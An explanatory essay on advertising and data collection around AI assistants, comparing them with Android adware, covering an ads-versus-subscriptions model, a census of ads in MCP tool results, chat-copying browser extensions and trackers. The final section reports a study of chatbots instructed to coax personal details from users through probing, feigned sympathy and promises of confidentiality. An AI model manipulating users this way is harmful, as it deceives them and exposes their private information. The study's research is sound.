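Checking a weather app doesn't reveal what someone wants to buy, so the companies that advertise there pay for clues such as location. Someone who asks ChatGPT for Mexican recipes for a dinner party has already supplied a clue. In January OpenAI illustrated its advertising plans with a hot sauce ad below such a request, and said the first ads would depend on the current conversation. An ad like that doesn't need an advertising ID or a record of where the user has been.

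This is a difference from Android apps, but operators may not stick to it. By the time the ads launched, OpenAI was also using past chats. Some defenders of ads want operators to go further. Thompson favours personalised ads partly because the purchases they lead to would give OpenAI "a richer understanding of individual users". Eric Seufert, who writes Mobile Dev Memo, sees no reason why a chatbot's ads should relate to the conversation, since an operator can choose them using profiles of people's behaviour. Altman came round to advertising because of Instagram, whose ads he says have "added value to me" (Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT pivot*). Meta targets those ads using what it knows about each person.

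When OpenAI announced its ads, Stratechery called them an important step but not yet "the right ones". ATXP's *Ben Thompson on OpenAI, Commerce, and Ads*, which summarizes a January interview with Thompson, explains one objection, that people start to doubt an answer when an ad relates directly to it. A reader who sees hot sauce advertised below a recipe may wonder whether ChatGPT chose the recipe to sell the sauce. An ad for running shoes wouldn't raise that suspicion, but OpenAI would have to know from another conversation or another source that the reader runs. It is therefore hard for an operator to avoid suspicion without tracking people.

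### A model of ads and subscriptions

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, work out what an operator would do if it could sell both ads and subscriptions and wanted to make as much profit as possible. It offers several plans, and each consumer picks one or does without. The model has four main quantities:

- The consumer's type, θ, is how much they value each extra unit of quality. Consumers know their own type, but the operator knows only how types are spread across the population.
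- Quality, q, covers the capability of the model, the computing effort behind each answer and the number of messages allowed. Each extra unit costs more to supply than the last.
- Ad intensity, α, runs from 0 (no ads) to 1 (as many as the service can carry).
- The price, T, is what the consumer pays for the plan.

A consumer's benefit from a plan is:

θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here δ is the share of quality that ads destroy at full intensity. Ji and colleagues argue that ads make an answer less valuable because a sponsored recommendation may suit the user less well, and because people may trust the answer less even when it contains no ads. Users may also hold back details that the assistant needs. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 US users in which 27% said ads would make them less willing to use personalisation.

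The operator's ad income from each consumer is:

λqα + r̄(α − α²/2)

The second part is what the operator earns just by showing ads, and each additional ad adds less than the one before. The first part grows with the assistant's quality, because a better assistant understands more about what someone wants and can pick ads they are more likely to click. Ji and colleagues assume this effect rather than measure it, though Google and Microsoft both describe using the content of AI conversations or answers to choose ads.

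An operator that improves its cheapest plan earns more from the ads in it. But a better cheap plan also gives customers on expensive plans more reason to switch to it, so the operator has to lower the prices of the expensive plans to keep those customers.

### Who gains and who loses

The example below uses δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r̄ = 0.15, from one of Ji and colleagues' illustrations. For readability, the example measures quality in points from 0 to 100 and assumes that consumers value each point at between nothing and a dollar, with every value equally common. The dollar amounts follow from their formulas but do not estimate real prices.

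| Value of a point | Plan if the operator sells only subscriptions | Plan if it can also sell ads | Benefit without and with ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | No useful service | Full ads, no useful service | $0, $0 |
| 50 cents | No useful service | 20 points, full ads, $3.00 | $0, $1.00 |
| 75 cents | 50 points, no ads, $31.25 | 43 points, ad intensity 0.71, $14.08 | $6.25, $4.29 |
| 90 cents | 80 points, no ads, $56.00 | 80 points, no ads, $59.75 | $16.00, $12.25 |

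Altman has in mind the person who values a point at 50 cents. An operator that sells only subscriptions offers them nothing, because a plan cheap enough for them would attract customers who now pay much more. Once the operator can sell ads, improving this person's service raises ad income enough to make up for the lost subscription income. They get 20 points, the ads spoil 60% of them, and the remaining 8 are worth $4 to them. After paying $3, they are $1 better off.

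The 75-cent person pays less than half as much as before but gets a worse deal. The operator supplies 43 points of quality instead of 50, and ads then spoil about 43% of that, leaving this person with about half the useful quality they had before.

The 90-cent person never sees an ad and gets the same service, but pays about 7% more. Without ads, switching to the 75-cent person's plan would have left them with a benefit of $13.75. Ads have made that plan worse, so switching would now leave them with only $7.96, and the operator can charge them more before they would consider it.

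In this example, 42% of consumers gain from ads, a third lose, and a quarter get no useful service either way. Consumers as a group are about 17% worse off, while the operator's profit rises by more than they lose. Ji and colleagues show more generally that whenever ads are profitable enough to use but not so profitable that everyone sees them, everyone on a plan with some or no ads loses, and at least some people on plans with full ads gain.

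This supports the claim that ads can bring service to people who would otherwise have none. It also weakens the idea that having paying customers stops an operator from degrading its service. The operator in the model is willing to let ads make its middle plans worse, partly because customers on its best plan then have less reason to downgrade.

Ji and colleagues' comparison makes advertising look better than it otherwise would, because in the model an operator without ads gives nothing useful to people who can't pay. But ChatGPT had a free version for more than three years before it carried any ads, because investors covered the losses. Investors may eventually stop, which would make the comparison more relevant.

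### Why a moderate limit can beat a ban

Ji and colleagues also examine the effect of capping ad intensity. In one example, ads at full intensity reduce an answer's quality by 90%, but better answers greatly increase ad income (δ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, r̄ = 0.18). On the same scale as before, the average consumer's benefit is $3.16 with no limit, $4.17 with a complete ban and $4.90 with a cap of 0.78.

Without a cap, ads ruin the cheaper plans. A moderate cap makes those plans more useful, so the operator has to give people on expensive plans a better deal to keep them. If the cap is too tight, ads no longer bring in enough to pay for quality on the cheapest plans, and many people on them lose their service.

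A cap on ad intensity doesn't always help consumers. When some of them get no useful service, as in the table, lowering the cap slightly below full intensity makes consumers as a group worse off, because a few more people lose the service that ads were paying for. A complete ban on ads in that example would still leave the average consumer better off than no cap, at $4.17 against $3.45, although the 50-cent person would lose useful service. The best policy therefore depends on how much ads harm answers and how much ad income rises when answers improve, and nobody has measured either well.

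The effect of cheaper computing is more reassuring. Ji and colleagues find that when quality costs less to supply, the operator improves its answers and shows no more ads than before, and no consumer is worse off. Its ad income can still rise because the ads appear beside better answers. In one of their examples, halving the cost of quality raises ad income by 3.6%.

More profitable ads have the opposite effect. If λ and r̄ together exceed δ, even the people who value quality most see ads, and the ad-free plan disappears. OpenAI has promised to always offer an ad-free plan. If ads become as lucrative as it hopes, keeping that promise could cost it money.

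### Ads that users can't see

Consumers in the model know exactly how much the ads reduce quality, and the operator keeps to the ad intensity it announced. The operator therefore can't harm people without having to charge them less. Adware makers earned money because their users didn't know how much the ads would reduce quality, and the makers didn't keep to an announced level of advertising. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it difficult to monitor sponsored answers and targeting, and leave open what would happen if an operator could depart from the ad intensity it announced.

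Suppose the operator quietly raises ad intensity on the 75-cent person's plan from 0.71 to 1. It earns an extra $3.06 from ads, but the plan's useful quality falls from 24.5 points to 17.1. The plan is then worth $12.86 to this person, who pays $14.08 for it. They would cancel if they could see the change, but otherwise they would keep paying. Owners of phones running SlopAds were in a similar position, though they lost mostly battery and data.

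The model also has only one operator. Ji and colleagues approximate competition by having the operator care about consumers' benefit as well as its own profit, but no rival takes its customers. In reality, a 90-cent person annoyed at paying $59.75 could move to Claude. Leaving out rivals may make the model too pessimistic about operators, although its assumption that users can see the harm makes it too optimistic.

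Rivals matter more when people can easily switch. Thompson argues that ads would make ChatGPT's position much stronger, and that a competitor would have to change the habits of ChatGPT's users one person at a time. If Thompson is right, OpenAI can invest in a better service for the long term, but it can also treat its users somewhat worse because fewer of them will leave.

### What critics say in reply

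Critics accept that OpenAI wants to keep its users, but doubt that this will restrain it much. Pixel Envy's *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* points to Google's search engine, Instagram and YouTube, which keep growing even though they carry so many ads that they frustrate people. Their owners are as well known as OpenAI. Users of assistants may be just as tolerant. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of the 409 users surveyed said they would keep using free versions that had ads.

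In *Advertising Will Change AI*, a writer known as dfewer argues that ads give an operator a second customer, the advertiser, who has more money than the user. On this view, the operator gradually shifts from improving the assistant for users to shaping users for advertisers. The need to pay for free access, which torch apps also offered, is a reason to have some ads but doesn't limit how many an operator adds.

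Critics also point to Altman's change of mind about ads. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) links this change to internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026.

Altman is probably right that users would reject an assistant that behaved like the trainer in Anthropic's commercial. The trainer names the product and reads out a discount code, so the sales pitch is obvious. Users would find much less to reject in an assistant that mentioned a sponsor's insoles only a little more often than it otherwise would.

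## The case that the likeness lies with outside developers

Google made the Android operating system and ran its app store. Other companies, some as small as Yingmob with its 25 employees, made adware such as HummingBad and SlopAds. An AI operator such as OpenAI is arguably closer to Google's position than to Yingmob's. On this view, the counterparts of adware makers are the outside developers who build tools, browser extensions and apps around assistants.

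Many of these developers give their products away, and few have a well-known brand to protect. If they are the ones who resemble Android adware makers, ChatGPT's users could lose attention and privacy to them even if OpenAI keeps every promise it has made about ads.

### How an ad gets into a tool's results

An AI agent is an assistant that carries out tasks, often with tools that other people run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which an agent calls those tools and receives their results. Suppose someone asks an agent to find a cheap hotel in Lisbon:

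1. The agent's model reads the descriptions of tools on an MCP server, a program that an outside developer provides.
2. The model picks a hotel search tool and fills in the city and dates.
3. The server returns a list of hotels. Its owner may have put a sponsored hotel first, or added affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission if someone books.
4. The agent adds the list to the text its model is working from, and the model writes an answer.

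On a phone, an ad SDK draws the ad on the user's screen. When an ad is in a tool's results, the user sees the ad and any label only if the model repeats them. The model might recommend a sponsored hotel but leave out the word "sponsored", or ignore the hotel. US and EU rules on labelling ads assume that a person sees the ad and its label together.

### A census of ads for agents

Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, tried to count the MCP servers that carry ads. No complete list of servers exists, so they collected public traces of them, including entries in 41 directories, security certificates, configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and ad networks' documentation. They found 332,130 addresses and contacted each one on 12 November. Of these, 101,363 responded without requiring a login and listed their tools.

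The researchers then called the tools to see whether ads came back. They called only tools that read information, to avoid changing anything or charging an advertiser for a click, and a language model wrote a suitable question for each one. They got usable results from 214,186 tools on 79,892 servers. Developers also distribute MCP servers as packages that people run on their own computers, so the researchers read the code of 122,656 packages without running it.

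Software searched all this material for signs such as affiliate codes or the word "sponsored". Language models then reviewed the suspicious cases and samples of the rest, using a written definition that required evidence of a paid relationship. The sponsor of a clinical trial, for example, did not count.

| | Number checked | With signs of ads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open servers | 101,363 | 579 | 0.57% |
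| Packages | 122,656 | 52 | 0.04% |

Of the 579 servers, 495 mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions, 226 returned ads when called, and 142 did both. The reviewers did not look at every server, so they missed some. Allowing for those, Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that 496 of 87,958 servers return ads, about twice the number they confirmed but still only 0.56%.

These figures are a lower bound for other reasons too. Another 159,724 addresses required a login, and the two largest directories blocked the researchers' software. Even on the open servers, the researchers called fewer than a third of the tools and tested most of those with only one question. They left out tools that can do more than read, including any that place orders, which may be attractive places for ads. On the other hand, they did not verify that anyone had been paid.

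### Who places the ads

Pouryousef and colleagues found 173 ad networks for agents and chat apps. Of these, 27 run their own MCP servers, 39 offer an SDK or similar connection for agents and MCP servers, and 107 serve only chat apps and the programs people use to run agents. The networks range from OpenAI's and Microsoft's own advertising businesses to tiny start-ups, including three named IdlePay.

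Hardly any server owners seem to use these ad networks. Only 10 server descriptions mentioned one. The researchers identified who placed 3,012 of the 5,163 distinct ads they examined, and server owners placed 93% of those. The true share may be lower, because an owner's own ads are the easiest to recognise and the other 2,151 ads could include more from networks.

Most of the owners' ads are affiliate links. One server, wem3.ai, sends people to shops through its own web address and the affiliate network Awin, so it can earn a commission on products it might have listed anyway. The code in some packages adds the owner's Amazon affiliate tag.

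HummingBad's makers made money from clicks and installs, whereas an affiliate usually earns nothing until someone buys, and so gains nothing by faking clicks. But a server owner still has a reason to favour products that pay a commission over better ones that don't, as a financial adviser on commission does.

### Missing labels and hidden destinations

Pouryousef and colleagues drew on US and EU guidance to check 6,499 ads for five pieces of information that would help an agent recognise them as ads.

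| What the ad includes | Share of ads |
|---|---|
| The advertiser's name | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship, such as a commission | 28.7% |
| An explicit "sponsored" label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| The reason for choosing this ad | 5.5% |

No ad had all five, and 42.2% had none. Owners may have a financial reason to leave out the label, because in experiments the researchers cite, agents were less likely to choose an item marked as sponsored.

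In 64.9% of cases, neither an agent nor a person could tell from the link where it led. Most of these links go first to the server owner's site, which forwards the visitor to the shop, and the rest go through an affiliate network. Forwarding is a common way to count affiliate clicks, so owners may not be trying to hide anything. But it makes the ads hard to block. EasyList, a widely used list for ad blockers, recognised only 4.5% of the links.

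Some servers choose ads to suit the question. The researchers put several questions to each of 171 tools and measured how much the ads overlapped, from 0 (no ads in common) to 1 (identical sets). Repeating a question gave an overlap of 0.94. Changing the topic lowered it by 0.42, and changing only what the user wanted, such as by asking to buy something, lowered it by 0.40. But for 45% of the tools, the topic made no difference. The labelling did not change with the question.

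Owners mostly place their own ads, so a few networks couldn't introduce a standard label for most of them. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore propose adding one to MCP itself. Each ad would carry a note giving its advertiser, the reason it was selected and the link's destination, and the program on the user's screen could display the note regardless of what the model wrote. Owners could still lie or leave the note out, but directories could compare it with the affiliate codes in the links.

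### A small problem or an early one

On one reading of the census, advertising in MCP is a small problem and may stay small. Grace and colleagues collected free Android apps in early 2011, when Google's app store was about two and a half years old, and 52.1% of them already contained an ad library. MCP was two years old at the time of the census, and barely one server in 200 showed signs of ads. Many servers probably connect agents to a product their owner already sells, so the owner doesn't need advertising. An unlabelled affiliate link can mislead people, but it is much less harmful than taking over someone's phone.

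Pouryousef and colleagues favour the other reading, that this is an early market. They expect ads for agents to become more common, partly because so many networks already sell them. The number of servers is also a poor measure of how many people see the ads, since one popular shopping server could handle more requests than thousands of rarely used ones. Similarly, most unwanted installs come from Google's Play store, even though unwanted apps are a tiny share of its installs.

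The number of networks is weak evidence of demand because starting an ad network for agents is cheap, some of the 173 have already shut down, and few servers appear to be customers. A second census in a year would be more informative. For now, the census supports the third view only modestly. The evidence about outside developers who collect people's conversations is much stronger.

### Browser extensions that copy conversations

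A browser extension is a small program that adds a feature to a web browser, such as blocking ads. Urban VPN Proxy is a free one that promises privacy by sending the user's traffic through other computers. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that it was also copying people's conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. It worked like this:

1. The extension watched the user's browser tabs until they opened an assistant.
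2. It inserted a script into the page, written for that particular assistant.
3. The script replaced the browser functions that send and receive data, so every prompt and answer passed through it.
4. The extension sent copies to Urban VPN's servers.

The copying continued when the VPN was off, and users could stop it only by disabling or removing the extension. The code arrived in an automatic update on 9 July 2025, after many people had installed the extension. Check Point had feared that Yingmob's harmless apps could turn harmful in the same way.

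Koi found the same code in three other products from the same publisher, including an ad blocker. Together the four had more than 8 million users across the Chrome and Edge stores, though some of them may not have used an assistant.

Urban VPN's owner is affiliated with BiScience, a data broker. The extension's privacy policy said that it disclosed AI prompts "for marketing analytics purposes", while its Chrome store page declared that user data was not sold to third parties outside approved uses. BiScience also offers other extension developers an SDK that collects data about their users for sale. X-Mode offered app makers a similar deal for location data.

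Antipov (2026) reports in *Бесплатный VPN с двойным дном* (roughly, "A free VPN with a false bottom") that a Californian has sued Urban VPN's owner and wants the case to cover other users too. A federal court registered the case on 3 December 2026. The company denies collecting conversations covertly, and the public does not know how much it passed on or on what terms.

Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) describes two other extensions that posed as AI tools and copied chats with ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In March 2026, *On the radar*, from the security company Expel, reported several dozen incidents involving such extensions in one month. In July, the Ukrainian news site 24 Kanal described another extension, with about 100,000 users, that was presented as a way to improve prompts and took people's chats from nine AI platforms.

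*Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) identifies 154 previously unreported malicious extensions among 5,551 AI-themed ones launched between January and mid-September 2025, or just under 3%. Not all of them necessarily copied conversations. Still, this share is about five times the share of MCP servers with signs of ads, even though being malicious is a much stricter criterion than carrying an affiliate link.

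### Who buys the conversations

Companies want to know what people ask assistants and whether the answers mention their products. MFour, a market research company, sells them ChatGPT conversations from people who agreed to share their chat logs through its survey app. It can link each conversation to the same person's purchases, web browsing and visits to shops. As with a weather app that sells location data with consent, the information is very revealing, but people have at least chosen to share it.

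Some extensions disclose the terms under which they collect conversations. According to The Hacker News (2026), the web analytics company Similarweb's extension gained the ability to monitor AI conversations in May 2025. An update on 1 January 2026 added a pop-up that described this collection in full.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether people really agreed to share their AI conversations. Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*, which summarises a story in The Register, describes a sales email offering access to more than 150 million real conversations. The seller, Profound, helps companies track how they appear in AI answers. A critic says the chats were captured by browser extensions and include highly sensitive questions. Profound calls the accusation absurd and says everyone opted in.

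Removing names from the records doesn't necessarily protect the people in them. Briefly's *Chatbot data harvesting yields sensitive personal info* quotes a description of a database that replaces each person's identity with a hash but stores their chats word for word. Paying customers can search the chats, and many prompts contain real names, dates of birth or medical record numbers.

### Apps that resell a chatbot

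Some developers sell access to other companies' models through their own apps, known as wrappers. One of these, Chat & Ask AI, lets its more than 50 million users choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. 404 Media reported that a security researcher could read 300 million messages from over 25 million users because the app's database was open to outsiders. The messages reportedly included requests for help with suicide. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) adds that the database held data from the developer's other apps.

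OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports that CovertLabs found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of them AI apps. A share that high suggests the apps were not a random sample. These leaks are carelessness rather than adware, since nobody pays developers for them. But they show what a user risks by reaching a well-known model through a lesser-known company, because OpenAI's privacy promises do not bind other companies that build apps on its models.

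Many smaller chatbots also contain other companies' tracking code. *On the Security and Privacy of AI-based Mobile Health Chatbots* (2025) found it in 15 of 16 health chatbot apps. One app had 15 trackers, and one contained code from ironSource, the advertising firm whose software came preinstalled on some Android phones.

Trackers can pick up parts of a conversation without anyone intending it. Most chatbots give each chat a title based on the user's first message, such as "Anxiety and trouble sleeping", and often use it as the page title. Analytics and advertising code routinely reports page titles, which on a shop's website might be "Men's Running Shoes". Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot websites in May and found that 21 sent chat titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words. A legal assistant called AI Lawyer sent Meta and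 ByteDance the title and the user's email address in the same request.

If the third view were right about tracking, small specialist tools should be worse than general chatbots. The results are mixed:

| | General chatbots | Health, legal and education tools |
|---|---|---|
| Share of web requests that went to trackers | 22% | 39.7% |
| Sent chat titles to trackers | 13 of 25 | 8 of 17 |
| Sent users' exact words to trackers | 4 of 25 | 5 of 17 |

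The specialist tools sent a larger share of their traffic to trackers, but they were no more likely to send chat titles. Some general chatbots sent titles, including ChatGPT, which sent them to Meta. OpenAI has since removed the tracker, and xAI has done the same for Grok.

Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) give the third view more support in *Tracking Conversations*. They typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots. Three smaller services, ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt, sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, which lets a website's owner replay what visitors did. None of the three offered a private chat mode. In these tests, such modes on other assistants prevented any exposure of content or identity to outside companies.

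Jazlan and colleagues also summarise research, including *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps* (Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2026), on GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that outsiders can build and connect to other services. Some of the connected services collected data that OpenAI prohibits them from collecting, and only 5.8% disclosed their data collection in their privacy policies.

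### Who pays and who could stop it

| Around assistants | Closest case on Android | Who pays, and for what | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server with affiliate links | Free app with ads, some unlabelled | Shops, for sales | Operators, by showing users which results are paid |
| Extension that copies chats | App that sells location to X-Mode | Data brokers and marketers, for conversations | Google and Microsoft, which run the extension stores |
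| Chatbot site whose trackers read chat titles | App whose ad SDK collects location by default | Nobody pays for the titles, but the site gets analytics or ad measurement | The site's developer, by changing the settings |
| Wrapper app with an open database | None | Nobody | The app's developer |

Extensions that copy chats are the closest match to adware, and they may be harder to stop than hidden ads. Advertisers have a reason to pay for catching hidden ads, but marketers who buy copied chats get what they paid for and have no reason to complain.

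Google has a motive to act, because Urban VPN's extension also copied chats with Gemini. The Chrome store's rules forbid developers from passing user data to data brokers. Yet Google had given Urban VPN's extension a "Featured" badge, which it awards after a review, and one of the two fake AI tools had the same badge. OpenAI can do less about extensions, because they read its pages inside the user's browser.

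The tracking problem is easier to fix. After Bekos and colleagues contacted the websites, one, TheLawGPT, changed its tracker's settings to stop the leak.

Operators sometimes behave no better than outside developers. Character.AI, which runs its own chatbots, planned to auction the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

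Google itself made money from ads in other developers' Android apps, through AdMob. Anthropic and Microsoft already run directories of MCP servers, and Microsoft also sells ads. A company that does both can decide which outside tools people find, but it may also profit from the ads in those tools.

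## Whether advertising is what causes the data collection

Critics of ads in AI assistants assume that companies collect personal data largely because advertisers pay for it. If they are right, apps and assistants that charge users should collect much less. Researchers have tested this for phone apps by comparing free apps with their paid versions, and by following developers after Google and Apple restricted targeted advertising. There is less evidence about assistants, but OpenAI kept users' chats and trained models on them before it sold any ads.

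### Free apps and their paid versions

In *The Price is (Not) Right*, Han, Reyes and colleagues (2020) compared 5,877 free Android apps with paid versions from the same developers, which cost $2.35 on average. They ran both versions of each app at the same time on identical phones, while a program made the same random taps and swipes on each. In 1,599 pairs, the free version sent out sensitive data, such as the phone's advertising ID or location.

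| How much of this data the paid version sent to the same places | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 828 | 52% |
| Some | 255 | 16% |
| All | 516 | 32% |

Paying for the app ended these transfers in about half of cases and made no difference in a third. Random tapping misses some screens that a person would reach, so the free and paid versions may both send more data than the researchers saw.

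Whether the transfers stopped depended a lot on which company received the data. For the free apps that contacted each company, the next table shows how often the paid version did too.

| Company | What it offers developers | Free apps that contacted it | Paid version did too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteo | Ads | 199 | 2% |
| MoPub | Ads | 121 | 7% |
| Chartboost | Ads | 159 | 26% |
| Facebook | Social features, ads and usage statistics | 326 | 67% |
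| Google Analytics | Usage statistics | 108 | 68% |
| Unity | Game software, ads and usage statistics | 341 | 74% |
| Crashlytics | Crash reports | 406 | 85% |

The paid versions mostly did not contact companies whose main business is selling ads, as one would expect if advertising was the reason for the contact. They mostly still collected crash reports and usage statistics, which developers need for finding bugs and seeing which features people like, whether or not an app carries ads.

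Advertising may still cause some of the remaining transfers. Han and colleagues point out that an app without ads can collect data that helps target ads in other apps. Someone who buys a game has paid its developer, but Unity and Facebook can still profit from recognising that person's phone elsewhere.

Some of the collection is probably due to neglect. Among apps whose free version contained code from other companies, 45% kept all of it in the paid version, and 209 paid apps contained an ad library that their free version lacked. A zombie game with more than a million installs advertised its paid version as free of ads, but that version still sent Chartboost an identifier that is hard to reset, as the free version did.

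Most buyers would not expect this. The researchers showed 998 Americans a popular free app, such as Instagram, next to an imaginary 99-cent version without ads. On average, participants thought the paid version would be less likely to share their data with advertisers or other companies. One reasoned that the paid version would have less use for the data "because it isn't trying to sell me anything". But only 29% said the two versions would treat personal data differently when first asked an open question, so the more specific questions may have suggested the idea to some participants. Privacy policies would rarely have corrected the mistake, since only 3.7% of the 2,499 pairs whose separate policies the researchers could compare had policies that described any difference between the versions.

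### When targeted ads stop paying

Google ran something close to an experiment in 2019, when it banned targeted advertising in Android apps for children under 13. The apps could still show ads from approved networks, so developers could still earn money from children's attention but no longer from data about them.

*Ban Targeted Advertising?* (Kircher and Foerderer, 2024) compared 2,917 games rated for ages 10 and up, which the ban covered, with 2,917 similar games rated for 13 and up, which it did not. The paper used a smaller sample of 396 developers to study new releases.

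| Outcome | Chance without the ban | Effect of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| A game gets a new feature in a given month | 4.8% | 0.8 points lower, a fall of 17% |
| A game has left the store by the end of the study | 24.7% | 2.7 points higher, a rise of 11% |
| A developer releases a new game in a given month | 27.0% | 9.8 points lower, a fall of 36% |

The researchers couldn't see developers' ad income, but they found signs that losing it caused the decline. Games that could read a phone's location or identifiers became 29% less likely to get a new feature, while the effect on other games was too small to distinguish from chance. Developers with games both above and below the age limit also moved their effort to the games where they could still target ads. This is good evidence that data earned developers money through advertising.

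In *Effects of Banning Targeted Advertising*, Kircher and Foerderer conclude that the ban protected privacy but reduced innovation. It is harder to judge how much players lost, because the best-rated and most popular tenth of games received more new features after the ban, and some of the games developers abandoned may have mattered little to players.

The ban is a poor test of whether developers would stop collecting data once advertisers stopped paying for it. Google also prohibited these games from collecting data that identified children, so any fall in tracking could be due to that rule.

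Apple chose a milder measure in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,759 iPhone apps before and after the change. The apps could no longer get Apple's advertising ID without permission, but on average they contained about as many tracking libraries as before. Developers may have kept the libraries for measurement, for users who agreed to tracking, or because removing them was not worth the effort.

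Few developers reacted to Apple's tracking prompt by charging for downloads, according to a four-year study reported by PPC Land. More turned to in-app purchases, which 2,574 iPhone apps introduced and 626 dropped. But Android apps were moving the same way, with 3,286 introducing them and 1,343 dropping them, so the prompt can explain only part of the change. The estimated shift was larger among iPhone apps that tracked people, which suggests that losing tracking cost some developers money.

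### Assistants that collect chats without ads

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 privacy policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Most dated from May 2025, nine months before ChatGPT carried ads. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, although the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies did not address this.

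Anthropic is the most useful case because it rejects advertising in its assistant, so advertising can't explain why it changed its data policy in September 2025. Until then, it trained on consumers' chats only if they opted in. It then began training on them unless people opted out, and kept chats for five years if people allowed training, compared with 30 days if they refused.

A more likely explanation is that AI companies need text to improve their models. King and colleagues note that developers say they have gathered as much English text from the web as they can. Chats also show what people ask and which answers disappoint them. An operator with no advertisers therefore still has a strong reason to collect conversations.

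How long companies kept chats had no obvious link to advertising. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely, while Anthropic, Google and Microsoft generally deleted them after a time, with exceptions for purposes such as safety investigations. Google and Meta, which both earn most of their money from ads, differed on this, and so did Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which was selling ads at the time. Six companies are too few to rule out a link, and their policies may have changed since.

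Training on chats can invade privacy even if no advertiser is involved. People sometimes read the chats to help improve a model, and Google warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Contractors who reviewed conversations for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw information that identified users. A trained model can also memorise personal details and repeat them to someone else.

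The companies generally left business customers' chats out of training by default. OpenAI, for example, trained on an organisation's data only if the organisation agreed. Businesses can insist on confidentiality before they sign a contract, whereas a consumer has to find the right setting. A customer's bargaining power seems to matter, as well as whether the customer pays.

### What advertising adds

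Suppose someone asks an assistant how to tell two children that the family is moving to another city. An operator could use the conversation both to train a model and to choose ads, but it would need different information for each.

| | To train a model | To choose ads |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the message | Not needed | Needed to show that person an ad later |
| What the message implies | The model only has to learn to give a good answer | A parent of two is about to move |
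| What the person buys | Not needed | Shows whether the ad worked |
| How long the message is useful | Possibly for years | Mostly until the family has moved |

An operator that only wants to train a model can first remove much of the identifying information from chats. Microsoft said it removed names, phone numbers, and home and email addresses before training, although a detailed account of someone's life can identify them without a name. But an operator that wants to show the parent an ad for a moving company next week has a reason to keep the conversation linked to their account.

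Advertising also gives the operator a reason to find out what people do after they click on an ad, which is the purpose of OpenAI's tracking code on shops' websites.

Advertising may have less effect on how long operators keep chats. The family's plan to move will be useless to advertisers within months, although the children's ages could help target ads for years. Anthropic's five-year limit shows that an operator without ads may also want to keep chats for a long time.

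Companies also have reasons other than ads to build a profile of each user. By 2025, Microsoft's and OpenAI's assistants remembered details such as users' names, interests and goals by default, to personalise their answers. An operator that already has these profiles can start using them for ads without asking users for more information, as OpenAI did when it began using past chats. This conflicts with purpose limitation, the principle in privacy law that a company should use data only for the purpose for which it collected it.

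Advertising could also change which facts an assistant tries to learn. Someone who wants help breaking the news to their children doesn't need to say whether they rent or own their home, but a mortgage company would like to know. If advertising led assistants to ask about such facts more often, it would cause new data collection as well as new uses for old data. The policies that King and colleagues reviewed don't show whether this happens.

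### Sensitive facts without a permission prompt

Android's permissions protect a phone's sensors and stored data, but not what people write in a message. An Android app has to ask before it can read the phone's location, but an assistant can learn where someone lives without that permission if the user types it.

People also have more reason to give an assistant the facts it asks for. Someone who won't share their location with a weather app can often type in a city instead, but leaving a symptom out of a medical question may get them worse advice. People may also explain the background to a fact, which can be more revealing than the fact itself. King and colleagues give the example of a person who mentions both that they have HIV and that they caught it by injecting drugs.

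Intercepting traffic, which exposed the speedometer app, is also less useful with AI assistants. Chats are supposed to reach the operator, so intercepting one doesn't show how the operator later uses it.

An assistant can also encourage people to say more. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to chat with one of 12 chatbots. The researchers combined three AI models with four sets of instructions:

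- The ordinary chatbot simply talked with the user.
- The direct chatbot openly asked for personal details.
- The helpful chatbot answered each request first and then asked for details.
- The sympathetic chatbot did the same, but also offered emotional support, told short stories about other people and promised confidentiality.

The participants learned the study's full purpose only afterwards, and could then withdraw their data. More than 90% of those who used one of the three probing chatbots revealed personal information. When the researchers instead gave people a form before the chat and offered a more personalised experience in return, only 24% disclosed anything.

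The direct chatbot and the helpful chatbot collected the most details, but some were false. The researchers confirmed that 40 participants had given false information, and 33 of them had used one of these two chatbots. The sympathetic chatbot collected fewer details than these two but significantly more than the ordinary one. Participants considered it the least risky of the three probing chatbots and trusted it about as much as the ordinary one.

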